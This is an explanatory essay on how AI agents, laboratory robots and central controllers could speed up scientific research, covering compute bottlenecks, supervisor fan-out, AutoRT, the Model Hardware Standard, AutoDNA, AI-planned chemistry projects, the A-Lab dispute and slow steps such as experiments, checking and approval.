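An AI researcher often has to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and training takes computing time. For example, a company testing changes to its training method might need a day to write the code for each test and then six days to run it on 1,000 chips. With 10,000 chips for such tests, it could run ten at once.

If an AI agent writes the code in minutes, each test takes about six days instead of seven, which speeds up the project by a factor of 1.17. The company may still not finish more tests overall. If its researchers already prepared the next ten tests while the last ten were running, the chips were never idle, and the company still finishes ten tests every six days. Agents might write code for 500 tests in that time, but 490 would have to wait for chips.

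The company could run more tests on the same chips by making its training code faster. If the code ran twice as fast, the company could finish 20 tests in six days. Claude's results on Anthropic's training-code task are therefore relevant to the bottleneck. But engineers at a large AI company have probably tuned its main training code already, so another 52-fold gain there is unlikely.

The company could also run smaller tests. Using only 100 chips per test would let it run ten times as many tests, but a change that improves a small model may not improve a large one, so the company would still have to repeat the most promising tests at full size.

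The company could also choose its tests better. Suppose one idea in ten works. If the company could recognise half of the bad ideas in advance, it would need on average 5.5 tests instead of ten to find a good one, and would find 1.8 times as many good ideas with the same chips. This requires good judgment about research, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study seem to have fallen short on this.

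Computing time also limits mathematics, although an agent can often work on a proof for a few hundred dollars. OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems, then moved agents off the others once Navier–Stokes looked the most promising. AI companies also have to choose between using their chips to run research agents and using them to train models.

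## How one computer can direct many partly automatic robots

An AI agent can check a proof entirely on a computer, but the microbiologist's experiments require handling plates of bacteria. Suppose she has a machine for each physical step: a liquid handler that moves measured amounts of fluid, an incubator that keeps plates warm, a reader that measures how cloudy each well is, and a robot arm that carries plates between them. Each machine carries out its step on command, and a controller would direct them all.

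### The layers of control

The controller's job has several layers, which work at very different speeds. The table shows these layers for a hypothetical experiment, from the microbiologist's goal down to the robot arm's grip, with approximate times.

| Layer | Example | Time available for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, in ordinary language | Find out how 40 strains grow at three temperatures | Hours or days |
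| Plan | Fill the plates, warm them, measure them every ten minutes | Minutes |
| Schedule | Plate 7 gets the reader at 10:42 | Seconds |
| Commands to each machine | Set the incubator to 37 °C | About a second |
| Local control inside the machine | Grip the plate a little tighter | Thousandths of a second |

Language models are most useful in the top two layers. According to *Physical Agentic AI* (2026), older planning software can guarantee that a plan follows its rules, but it needs a very precise description of the task, which is hard to get from an ordinary request. Designers therefore combine language models with other software. In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (2026), a model chooses subtasks for a team of robots, and a separate algorithm assigns them to individual robots. *PUDA* (2026) describes a system for automated laboratories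 in which AI agents choose the next experiment and other software controls how commands reach the machines.

The bottom layer has to stay inside the robot because it has so little time to react. If a plate slips from the arm's grip, it falls about five centimetres in the first tenth of a second. A language model that takes two seconds to answer would be too late to help. A sensor in the gripper can detect the first slight movement and trigger a tighter grip without contacting another computer. A walking robot has to keep its balance locally for the same reason.

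Emergency stops have to work even when the network fails or the controller is giving bad instructions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, therefore calls for stops that don't depend on the AI model.

A central computer can choose each robot's next task, because a delay of a few seconds hardly matters when the task takes minutes. A good choice also depends on facts that a robot arm's own sensors can't detect, such as whether yesterday's plates showed anything interesting. In 1962, Good suggested putting the robots' "brains" in the main machines, which would centralise more of the control than engineers do now.

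### AutoRT

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that assigned tasks to many robots at once. Google DeepMind built it to collect varied data for training robots. Each robot had wheels, a camera and one arm, and drove around an office building until it found some objects. An AI model described what the camera showed, and a language model proposed tasks, such as picking up a sponge.

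The language model then checked each task against a list of rules that excluded sharp objects and anything heavier than a book. It either rejected the task or chose one of three ways to control the arm: a simple fixed program for picking things up, a trained AI model named RT-2, or a person working by remote control. Over seven months, 53 robots in four buildings made about 77,000 attempts, with more than 20 running at the busiest times.

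| What controlled the arm | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | 73,293 | 21% |
| Person by remote control | 3,060 | 82% |
| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7% |

Fewer than a quarter of all attempts succeeded. People controlled the robots in 4% of attempts, which produced about 14% of the successes. The language model was much better at choosing tasks than the robots were at carrying them out. In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, 228 were safe and feasible. The rule check rejected 17 of the other 31, and the human operators rejected the remaining 14.

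The low success rates partly reflect the system's purpose, which was to gather varied data rather than to tidy offices. AutoRT also needed a lot of supervision. One person could watch three to five moving robots, or up to eight that stayed in one place. Unless the robots worked behind a barrier, somebody had to keep all of them in sight.

Engineers have since worked on the robots' skills and their coordination. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes OpenVLA, a control model trained on 970,000 recorded robot attempts, and Google's Gemini Robotics models, which the company tested on unfamiliar objects and several types of robot. These models turn an instruction into movements, but a separate system may still have to choose the tasks and check the results. AutoRT's robots worked on separate tasks, whereas laboratory machines often have to take turns using equipment and pass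 samples to one another.

### The Model Hardware Standard

To direct a laboratory, a controller must be able to communicate with each machine. Instruments from different manufacturers often can't exchange data, so specialists spend weeks or months building connections between them. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic announced the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which it had begun developing with the Janelia Research Campus, a biology research centre in Virginia. The company says the standard cuts this work to hours or minutes.

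MHS gives each machine a driver, a piece of software that translates between the machine and a computer. The driver uses a few simple commands, such as "read" to get a temperature and "write" to set one. Users can describe in ordinary language any details that aren't in the code, such as how much a robot arm weighs, or let an AI agent interview them. The driver uses these notes to produce a reference file that lists what the machine can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce.

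*LAP* (2026), a separate proposal for connecting AI agents to instruments, explains that older laboratory standards don't do this job because they assume the exact commands have been programmed in advance. An AI agent instead starts with a goal and has to find out what the instrument can do and whether a particular action is safe.

Under MHS, an agent can send commands one at a time or write a script that the machines follow on their own. A script suits work that is too fast for a language model or lasts all night. The quantum-computing company QuEra used Claude to write one that restores a laser to its correct frequency after a disturbance. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) explains that the script supervises circuits that correct the laser within microseconds. The script runs without an AI model and succeeded in 695 of 700 trials.

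Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested the safety limits by creating six faults, including a missing plate and an active emergency stop. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* reports that MHS blocked all six before any machine moved. The test was small, and the limits depend on people entering correct information. If someone types the wrong maximum speed for an arm, the driver will enforce it.

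These early results come from Anthropic and its partners. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that a common driver makes machines easier to connect but doesn't help an AI model understand fluids or collisions. Anthropic says the standard doesn't yet work with machines that lack a programming interface. But according to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the partners' accounts, the Carnegie Mellon researchers connected a plate reader that people normally operate through a screen. At the announcement, Anthropic gave access only to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers and invited others to join a waiting list. It plans to make the standard open source but gave no date.

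### Robots per supervisor

Even with good connections, robots sometimes need a person's help. Researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define it as

fan-out = (N + I) / I = N/I + 1

where N is how long a robot can work before it needs attention, and I is how much of the person's time each intervention takes. If a robot runs for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of help, the fan-out is 20/2 + 1, or 11. While one robot works for 20 minutes, the person has time to help ten others. The extra one is the robot that she has just left.

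Now suppose a controller can resolve nine faults in ten by itself. Each robot then needs a person only once in about 200 minutes, and the fan-out rises to 200/2 + 1, or 101. If the controller takes three seconds to deal with a fault, the same formula shows that it could look after 401 robots that fail every 20 minutes, so the person would become the bottleneck long before the controller did.

These figures are upper limits. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, apply the formula to identical robots whose work doesn't depend on one another. The calculation also assumes that robots fail at evenly spaced times. If faults arrive at random and repairs vary in length, several robots will sometimes wait in line. Standard queueing theory then predicts that an average of about 8.4 of the 11 robots will be working, compared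 with ten if none had to wait.

The figure of 101 also assumes that the tenth fault takes no longer to fix than the other nine would have. The controller will probably settle the easy faults and leave the hard ones to people. If each remaining fault takes a person ten minutes, the fan-out is only 200/10 + 1, or 21. The controller also has to recognise when it has failed. A robot that wrongly reports success may ruin plates for hours without appearing in anyone's queue.

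Interventions also take longer as the number of robots grows. Olsen and Goodrich list four parts of an intervention: choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. They think understanding the robot's situation probably limits fan-out the most. A supervisor of 101 robots would see each one about every three hours and 20 minutes, by which time she might have forgotten what it was doing.

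She may also check on a robot too soon because she distrusts it, or too late because she trusts it too much. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can, and finds that the two most common formulas overestimate fan-out. AutoRT's three to five moving robots per person show how far practice can fall below a calculation like the one that gives 101.

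### More experiments at once

A controller with enough machines could run a hundred three-day cultures at the same time. Each culture would still take three days, but all hundred would be finished in that time, instead of the 300 days they would take if the microbiologist could run only one at a time.

Running more experiments at once shortens a project less when each round depends on the results of the last. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 possible doses of an antibiotic and wants the lowest one that stops a strain from growing. With ten cultures at a time, she can test ten evenly spaced doses, find the two between which growth stops, and test ten more doses in that gap. Each round narrows the range about elevenfold, so she needs four rounds, which take 12 days at three days each.

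With 100 cultures at a time, each round narrows the range about a hundredfold, so she needs two rounds, or six days. Using ten times as many cultures makes the search only twice as fast. Even if she tested every dose at once, she would still wait three days for the answer.

Robots can shorten an experiment by reducing the time spent waiting for a person, but they can't make bacteria grow faster. If a culture is ready for its next step at midnight, a robot can carry out the step then, while a scientist might not do it until nine in the morning.

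### Shared machines, copied mistakes and broken parts

The microbiologist wants to measure each plate every ten minutes. If the arm and the reader need one minute per plate, one reader can serve ten plates, so she needs ten readers for 100 plates. More incubators or a better controller would not reduce that number, and a second arm would not help if the reader is already busy all the time.

Machines that share equipment can also block one another. The arm may be holding one plate while it waits for the reader, and the reader may contain another plate that only the arm can remove. Both machines are then stuck, even though neither is faulty. The schedule has to prevent this, for example by always keeping a shelf empty so the arm can put its plate down.

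A central controller can also copy one mistake to every robot. Suppose 100 technicians each prepare one culture, and each has a 2% chance of using the wrong amount of sugar. On average, two cultures will be wrong, and they will probably stand out from the rest. If one controller plans all 100 cultures and has the same 2% chance of error, most batches will be correct, but in one batch out of 50 every culture will be wrong. The cultures in that batch will match, so the repetition will give the microbiologist false confidence in the result.

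She can reduce the risk by running a new plan on one plate before the controller sends it to every machine. Software can also look for mistakes. The VERID system, described in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), compares commands with a continually updated computer model of the laboratory before sending them to the machines. In supervised runs, a person must also approve the script. These checks can prevent a collision, but they may not catch an experiment that runs safely with the wrong amount of sugar.

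Fixing other faults requires an understanding of how physical things behave. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech used MHS to measure protein in samples, some of which formed bubbles. Claude treated the resulting errors as a software problem and repeated the step in the same well. According to noze, this made more bubbles. The researchers had to tell Claude to move to a clean well and mix the liquid less, which it did for the rest of the run.

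Fixing some faults also takes physical work. A jammed arm can't usually free itself, and a fixed arm can't pick up a plate that has fallen behind the incubator. If this happens at one in the morning and a technician arrives at eight, a fault that takes two minutes to fix delays the work by seven hours. Sometimes another machine can fix the problem. When a camera at the company Tetsuwan Scientific detected bubbles in a tube, the company's system found a centrifuge elsewhere in the laboratory and proposed using it to remove them.

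People may also want the controller to wait for their approval. During QuEra's tests, Claude often stopped to ask for confirmation before actions it judged slightly risky, and some experiments sat idle overnight. QuEra's team preferred this to an agent that was not cautious enough.

### Central control and robots that coordinate among themselves

Robots can share out their work without a central controller. In a simple auction, each robot calculates how long a task would take it and sends the figure to the others, and the robot with the lowest figure takes the task. If one robot breaks down, the rest can carry on, whereas the failure of a central controller may stop every robot unless a spare can take over or each robot already has its next instructions.

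The auction can give a poor result because it assigns one task at a time. Suppose robot A could fetch a plate in one minute or refill a bottle in two, while robot B would need two minutes for the plate and ten for the bottle. Robot A wins the auction for the plate, and robot B has to spend ten minutes on the bottle. A controller that considered both tasks together would give robot A the bottle and robot B the plate, and they would finish in two minutes. More elaborate auctions can avoid this mistake, but the robots have to exchange more information.

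Central control gets harder as the number of robots grows. Ten robots sharing a floor form 45 pairs that could collide, and 100 robots form 4,950. A controller can leave most collision avoidance to the robots, which can detect and steer around their neighbours.

Central scheduling suits the microbiologist's laboratory, where a few machines stay in place, share a reader and have a reliable network. Robots searching a forest for rare plants may do better coordinating among themselves, because they can divide the ground and may lose contact with the base.

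A system can also use both methods at once. In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation*, the language model chooses which robots should coordinate among themselves under a set protocol. It assigns specific subtasks to the rest and specifies which must come first. The model receives reports on unfinished tasks and areas that no robot has visited recently, so it can divide the team differently the next time it runs.

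## What robot laboratories have achieved

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots run them, and the results guide the next choice. Such laboratories are older than today's language models. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a review of the field, describes Adam, a machine that proposed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast metabolism. Its designers reported Adam's discoveries in 2009, and manual experiments later confirmed them. The newest laboratories use language models, so a researcher can ask for an experiment in ordinary words, much as the microbiologist asked for a program.

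### AutoDNA

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is among the closest yet to having one computer run a whole room of machines. It coordinates more than 20 types of equipment to work with DNA and RNA, the molecules that carry genetic information. Its builders published their results in *Nature* on 4 November 2026, as 江 reports in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (2026).

An earlier version of the paper, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), describes six AI agents that divide the work. One designs the procedure, another searches the scientific literature, a third tracks reagents (the chemicals an experiment uses), and a fourth suggests improvements. The other two write code for the instruments, run it and check the results.

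In one test, the agents had to detect a particular genetic sequence in some samples. The code-writing agent needed plain-language descriptions of what each instrument could do, and without them it produced only a sketch that no machine could run. Given the descriptions, it wrote working code and had the robot arm close the tubes before warming them to prevent evaporation, although the request had not mentioned lids. It also noticed that its first draft left out a transfer of liquid, which would have made the machines heat and measure empty wells. The final results agreed with those that people got from the same samples by hand.

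In the largest demonstration, a user gave AutoDNA a single prompt asking it to store digital data in DNA and read the data back. The agents translated the data into sequences of DNA's four building blocks, and the machines then made the strands, stored them and read them with a sequencer. The version reported in *Nature* took about 200 hours, during which people supplied reagents and emptied waste. 江 reports that it took 11,382 hardware operations and that the system recovered the data exactly. That is about one operation a minute, but Wu and colleagues count every command to an instrument, so an operation can be as small as setting a temperature.

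The agents' work was about as good as that of experts. To find a better way to make DNA with enzymes, they changed the washing liquid, added a detergent and raised the concentrations of several ingredients. Each building block then attached correctly 97.7% of the time on average, close to the best published result from human scientists. Even at that rate, only about a quarter of strands with 60 building blocks would be complete. Wu and colleagues think blocks are missing mainly because the tiny magnetic beads that hold the strands clump together, a problem they hope to fix.

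The two reported speedups for AutoDNA don't show how much faster it is than a person. Wu and colleagues report that running procedures side by side cut the search for a better method from 1,434.7 minutes to 398.7, making it 3.6 times as fast. EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong's AutoDNA Coordinates Work* (2026) gives a factor of 3.2 for the *Nature* version. Both figures compare AutoDNA with the same machines doing one thing at a time, but a technician also prepares several tubes at once.

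The word "autonomous" also leaves out a lot of human work. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not living cells, so the microbiologist could not yet hand her bacteria over to the laboratory.

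### A month of chemistry

AutoDNA's users decided what it should do. In October 2026 Google and Molecule.one, a Polish company with a robotic chemistry laboratory, tested whether AI could also choose the research question. They combined Google's Gemini 4 Argon model with Maria, Molecule.one's system for planning and running experiments.

The researchers gave the AI only broad guidance. They asked for a valuable new reagent that would make a new kind of reaction possible, and for a procedure with every step in one container, to keep costs down. The AI proposed removing a single nitrogen atom from a molecule so that two common building blocks would join through a bond between carbon atoms. Many drugs contain structures of this kind.

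IT之家, a Chinese technology site that draws on reporting by TechCrunch, gives the dates.

| Date | Event | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October | Broad request for a new reaction | Researchers |
| By 5 October | Research idea and detailed plan | Gemini and Maria |
| 12 October | Design of 384 experiments in 30 minutes, followed by corrections | Maria, then chemists |
| 14 October | Start of the experiments | Robots |
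| About 20 October | End of the data analysis | Maria |
| Late October | Diagnosis of the failure and some checks by hand | Chemists |
| Late October | New experiments with different ingredients | Robots, to a plan by chemists and AI |
| 1 November | Evidence that the reaction works with many starting compounds | Chemists and AI |

The first round mostly failed. The robots made some promising intermediate products, but the nitrogen atom stayed where it was. Chemists examined the products and found that two ingredients in nearly all 384 experiments reacted badly with each other, which neither the people nor the AI had foreseen. One experiment had left out that combination, and it worked.

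The chemists and the AI then replaced the incompatible ingredient and changed other conditions. In the next round, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In the last round, the robots ran seven reactions in one container, and six gave the right product, according to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*.

In the first round, one mistake in a central plan spoiled nearly every experiment. A trial in a single tube might have revealed it sooner.

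Planning took 30 minutes of the 31 days, or about 0.07%. Running and analysing the first round took about six days, or 19%. An AI system that designed the experiments instantly would have shortened the project by only half an hour.

That tiny share shows how little time faster planning could still save, but not how much AI has already saved. If chemists had needed two weeks to design the 384 experiments by hand, the project would have taken about 45 days instead of 31, so AI planning alone would have made it 1.45 times as fast. The two weeks are a guess, since no human team planned the same experiments for comparison.

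More robots would probably not have helped either. Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships* advertises a capacity of 12,000 very small reactions a week. At that rate, the laboratory could run 384 in about five and a half hours. The rest of the six days must have gone to things like waiting for reactions to finish, measuring the products and interpreting the data.

The project ended with 52 compounds, according to Inc. Russia, and 39 of them had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. A compound can be missing from a catalogue because nobody has wanted to buy it, so this is weak evidence that the 39 are new. The new method uses a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as a specialised alternative, but nobody has yet shown that the method works on an industrial scale. These results come from a preprint by the two companies' own team. The preprint also reports that the AI misinterpreted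 some of the papers it cited.

Stan Jastrzębski, one of Molecule.one's founders, told TechCrunch that AI might develop a very different kind of science if it could work through ten thousand rounds of experiments by itself. The first round in October took about eight days from design to analysis. At that pace, ten thousand rounds in a row would take about 219 years. A laboratory can run many rounds at once, but then it can't use the results of one to design another. Jastrzębski's idea therefore needs much shorter rounds as well as more robots.

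### The basis of the claimed savings

Companies often express the gain from robots as the time one person would need to do the same experiments. One example is Molecule.one's earlier project with OpenAI, which the companies announced in June 2026. People asked GPT-5.4 to improve any of several important types of reaction. It chose one that joins parts of drug-like molecules through a carbon-nitrogen bond, and suggested adding a mild oxidising chemical.

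R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* reports that the robots ran 10,080 reactions over two rounds. The average yield, the share of the possible product that a reaction makes, rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Human chemists repeated 14 of the combinations by hand on a larger scale and got better yields with the additive in 11 of them. These repeats make the evidence stronger than the robots' results alone because very small reactions can behave differently from larger ones.

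The project took three months. According to XYZ's *Polski startup chwali się przełomem w wykorzystaniu AI w nauce*, OpenAI notes that a chemist running three reactions a day could not match the project's total in a decade. At 250 working days a year, the chemist would need more than 13 years, so the robots ran reactions about 54 times as fast.

But the factor of 54 measures throughput rather than the time to a discovery, because a chemist would probably not run 10,080 reactions to find out whether one additive helps. She might run 60, which would take her 20 working days at the same pace. She would know much less about which molecules the additive works with, but she could learn sooner that it works at all.

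The robots may also have been idle for most of the project. At Molecule.one's advertised capacity, 10,080 reactions take about six days. If the laboratory already had that capacity, the other 12 weeks went into work such as choosing the topic, planning, analysis and checking.

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, looked for a cheaper way to make a protein using the machinery of cells but no living cells. People chose the question, GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory prepared and tested more than 36,000 of them. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the companies' own paper, reports a 40% lower cost per gram than the best earlier result and 27% more protein per litre.

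If both percentages refer to the same earlier recipe, the cost per gram fell for two reasons. Getting 27% more protein from each litre would cut it by 21% even if the ingredients cost the same. For the cut to reach 40%, the ingredients for each litre must also have become about 24% cheaper.

It is unclear from these results how much time the AI saved. *Scientific American* reports that the work took two months, while *Nature*'s news service reports six. A person who tested one plate of 96 mixtures a day would need 375 working days to test 36,000, but would presumably test fewer and choose them differently. Michael Jewett, a bioengineer at Stanford University whose laboratory held the earlier record, called the result "a pretty big deal". His praise is more credible than the companies' own because they had beaten his laboratory's record. Yunxin Joy Jiao of OpenAI said that both teams were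 somewhat surprised when the first experiments made any protein at all.

*Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape* (Rapp, Bremer and Romero, 2024) describes SAMPLE, an enzyme laboratory from the University of Wisconsin–Madison that reduced the number of tests needed to find better enzymes. The researchers set out to make a family of enzymes that break down sugars withstand more heat. Four AI agents searched separately for better versions, while robots in a commercial laboratory made and tested the enzymes. All four agents found versions that could withstand at least 12 °C more than the starting enzymes, after testing less than 2% of the possible combinations.

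Testing 2% instead of everything cuts the number of tests 50-fold, but no sensible team would test everything. A fair comparison would give human protein engineers the same number of tests and see how much heat their best enzyme could withstand. The review *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes a more recent AI-run laboratory whose work was at least compared with a product that people use. It improved an enzyme for reading DNA, and after three rounds the best version made 37% fewer errors than a commercial one.

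The largest claimed increase in output over human researchers comes from XtalPi, a Chinese company that runs a robotic laboratory in Shenzhen. According to Mint, an average researcher makes one or two new prototype solar cells a day, and XtalPi says it is building a facility with the solar manufacturer JinkoSolar to test 1,000 a day. That would match the output of 500 to 1,000 researchers, but the rate is still only planned, and XtalPi is the only source for it. In a separate experiment at the City University of Hong Kong, robots made solar cells as well as people did and with more consistent results, which gives some support to the general idea of automating this work.

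XtalPi has also used its laboratory to search for a stomach-cancer drug. The company generated millions of possible molecules, narrowed them down to hundreds and had robots test those on lab-grown tissue. This led to a possible treatment. It is unclear how long the company would have needed without the robots. One of its managers says the basic cost of a running laboratory is electricity. Judging by AutoDNA, there are also the costs of reagents and of the people who make repairs.

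### The A-Lab dispute

Fast testing is of limited use if the laboratory misidentifies what it has made. The best-known dispute about this concerns the A-Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In 2023 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. People had chosen the targets using computer predictions. AI proposed the recipes, and robots mixed powders, baked them in furnaces and scanned the products with X-rays. Software then identified each product from its X-ray pattern.

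Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, studied the published data and concluded that the A-Lab had not made any new materials. One objection was that the software had interpreted the X-ray patterns badly. Another was that the predicted material and the real product may differ in how their atoms are arranged. The computer may predict that two metals alternate in fixed positions, while in the real product they are scattered at random among those positions. Chemists may have known the scattered version for years, but the two versions can produce such similar X-ray patterns that careless analysis confuses them.

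*Nature* later corrected the paper, as Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*. IT之家 now gives the result as 36 of 57 targets, which appears to be the corrected count. If so, the success rate fell from 71% to 63%.

The drop is small, and the correction matters more for what the laboratory made than for how many successes it had. The paper's original title referred to "novel materials", but an essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences cites it with a title that ends in "Inorganic Materials". Making 36 intended compounds in a few weeks is still an achievement for a robotic laboratory, though a much smaller one than discovering 36 materials would have been.

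Molecule.one's projects avoided part of this problem by having chemists check products or repeat reactions by hand. This took human time, but the October team also found the incompatible ingredients this way.

### Repairs and supervision

The A-Lab still runs through the night, and Sisson reports that it now completes rounds of experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. The robots can't always recover when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. The laboratory then messages a graduate student, who can look through its cameras from bed and try to fix the problem. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

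Long runs usually need human help even when the equipment is very reliable. Suppose one operation in 10,000 needs help. A run of 11,382 operations, as long as AutoDNA's, would need help about once on average and would have about a one-in-three chance of finishing without any. For an even chance, the rate could be no higher than about one operation in 16,400.

*Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists contamination, mixed-up samples, gradual changes and silent failures among the hazards of automated biology. If a sensor slowly loses accuracy without setting off an alarm, the robots will keep working and the agent will keep learning from false readings.

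Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, told TechCrunch that ordinary laboratories are hard to automate because people designed the work around themselves. People take care of many small details without noticing, and each one causes trouble for a robot. If a company automates one step, the steps around it become the new bottlenecks. Molecule.one tried to avoid this by developing its laboratory and its AI together.

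According to OpenAI, people in the June project still wrote the instructions, chose which proposals to test, corrected some of the plans and helped with basic laboratory work. They also checked the final result by hand and wrote the paper. Byrski describes the changes to the plans as minor, but the October project shows that a plan can need a major change.

Better robots could take over much of the refilling and repair. It is less clear how much of the supervision people should give up. Turner cites the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, who questions whether AutoDNA has enough human oversight even now. The researchers who ran the October project don't intend to hand over all the work yet. They think that more computing power could correct some of the AI's weaknesses, but that the agents also need considerable improvement.

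## The steps that remain slow: experiments, checking and approval

Even a robot laboratory that never needed repairs would have to wait for its bacteria to grow, and it couldn't make a mouse age faster. Other steps are slow because equipment is scarce, somebody has to check the results, or an institution has to give permission. The remedy depends on the cause. If researchers are waiting for a microscope, for example, the laboratory can buy a second one.

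### Four causes of delay

Natural processes cause some of the longest delays. Japan's National Institute for Materials Science kept a piece of steel under load for more than 40 years to measure how it slowly stretched. Engineers who can't wait that long heat the metal so that it stretches faster, then estimate what would happen at the normal temperature. This works only if the metal deforms in the same way at both temperatures. Field trials of crops are harder to speed up. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a realistic test of a drought-resistant crop takes one or more growing seasons, however well an AI system chose the plants.

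Scarce equipment and samples also slow research. Physicists and engineers spent ten years building the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and physicists can't test a theory that requires a larger machine until someone builds one. Some samples are scarce too, such as the rare metals in strong magnets, and astronomers who miss a star's explosion can't observe it later.

Checking can take as long as the original research. A project to repeat important cancer experiments began in 2013 and took eight years. Its organisers planned to repeat 193 experiments but completed 50, partly because the published papers left out details they needed. AI agents that record every step of an experiment could reduce the delay caused by missing details.

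Institutions also add delays. Blekhman complains that journals can take months to find reviewers and that the revisions they ask for can take years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on an ordinary application for a new drug within ten months of accepting it. People could change these rules, unlike the length of a growing season. Scientists already avoid some of the wait for journals by posting their papers online before review.

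### A survey of 637 scientists

In a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and the MIT research group FutureTech, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, such as physical experiments or data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall reports these figures in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Mihai Codreanu and colleagues published the survey in September 2026 as *AI in Science: Early Insights*.

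The scientists came from online panels, which may overrepresent frequent users of AI. More than three quarters of the scientists used AI tools frequently or intensively, so the 44% figure may be too high for scientists in general. The figure also depends on respondents' memory of how they worked two years earlier, and METR's first trial found that programmers can badly misjudge how AI has affected their work.

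A backlog of untested ideas can grow without research slowing down. For example, a laboratory that can test 20 ideas a year might have come up with 25 before AI and left five untested. If it comes up with 200 with AI, it leaves 180 untested but still tests 20. The extra ideas are useful only if the laboratory can pick out the best 20 to test.

In the survey, 89% of scientists who save time with AI also reported spending more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% reported spending more than a quarter. For most of them, checking probably reduces the gain without cancelling it. A researcher who saves ten hours and spends three of them checking is still seven hours ahead, unless she misses an error that loses her more time later. Codreanu told Hall that the burden varies greatly by field. A biologist with a prediction about a protein, for example, has to make the protein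 and test it in a living system.

Some of the checking also takes an expert. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked Google's Co-Scientist for ways to attack MYC, a protein that cells fail to control in most cancers. According to Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), which retells a report in *Nature*, she and a colleague first spent almost an hour correcting the system because it had treated certain protein clusters as the drug rather than its target. Overnight it read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one, an idea that her colleague said they had never considered.

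Without that hour of correction, all 108 strategies would have addressed the wrong question. Weeks later, Pertl repeated the request but limited it to the time and budget of a doctoral project, and Co-Scientist found no viable hypothesis. An AI system can thus produce a surprising idea overnight that a student doesn't have the time or money to test.

### What becomes scarce when reasoning is cheap

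Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory calls this shift the "scarcity inversion" in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*. He argues that once AI makes ideas and analysis plentiful, choosing, testing and approving the ideas will limit how fast research moves.

He gives the example of a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations reduce them to 40. The programme can afford to make six of these, and the testing instrument's schedule has room for only two. If the agents proposed 100,000 compositions, the instrument could still test only two. The extra 90,000 would help only if the simulations were good enough to find better candidates among them.

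Where computers can do the testing, results can arrive much faster. Mathematicians keep a table of the largest known networks of 126 types, and a computer can check any new entry exactly. From the start of 2026 to 7 October, people replaced 192 records across 80 of the 126 types. DeBardeleben cautions that the older history is incomplete and that the table can't show that AI caused the increase.

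Google DeepMind also expects ideas to become abundant while tests remain slow and costly. In one of its examples, José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of bacteria spreads resistance to antibiotics. Before they published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, which returned five possible explanations two days later and ranked the correct one first. Having that list at the start might have saved the team years, but they would still have had to do the experiments that ruled out the other four explanations. Nobody knows how much of the decade that would have taken.

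DeBardeleben accepts that AI systems that can produce these ideas will also make it easier to choose among them and check them, but argues that no amount of reasoning can supply a measurement that nobody has made. He adds that a person or institution has to answer for the consequences of some decisions, such as whether to accept the risk of a dangerous experiment.

His point about measurements is the stronger of the two, but a scientist who can predict a result well enough doesn't always need to measure it. His point about authority depends on what people are willing to delegate. Companies already let AI approve some software changes, and a laboratory could similarly let an AI system approve routine experiments while still holding its director responsible.

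### Choosing better experiments

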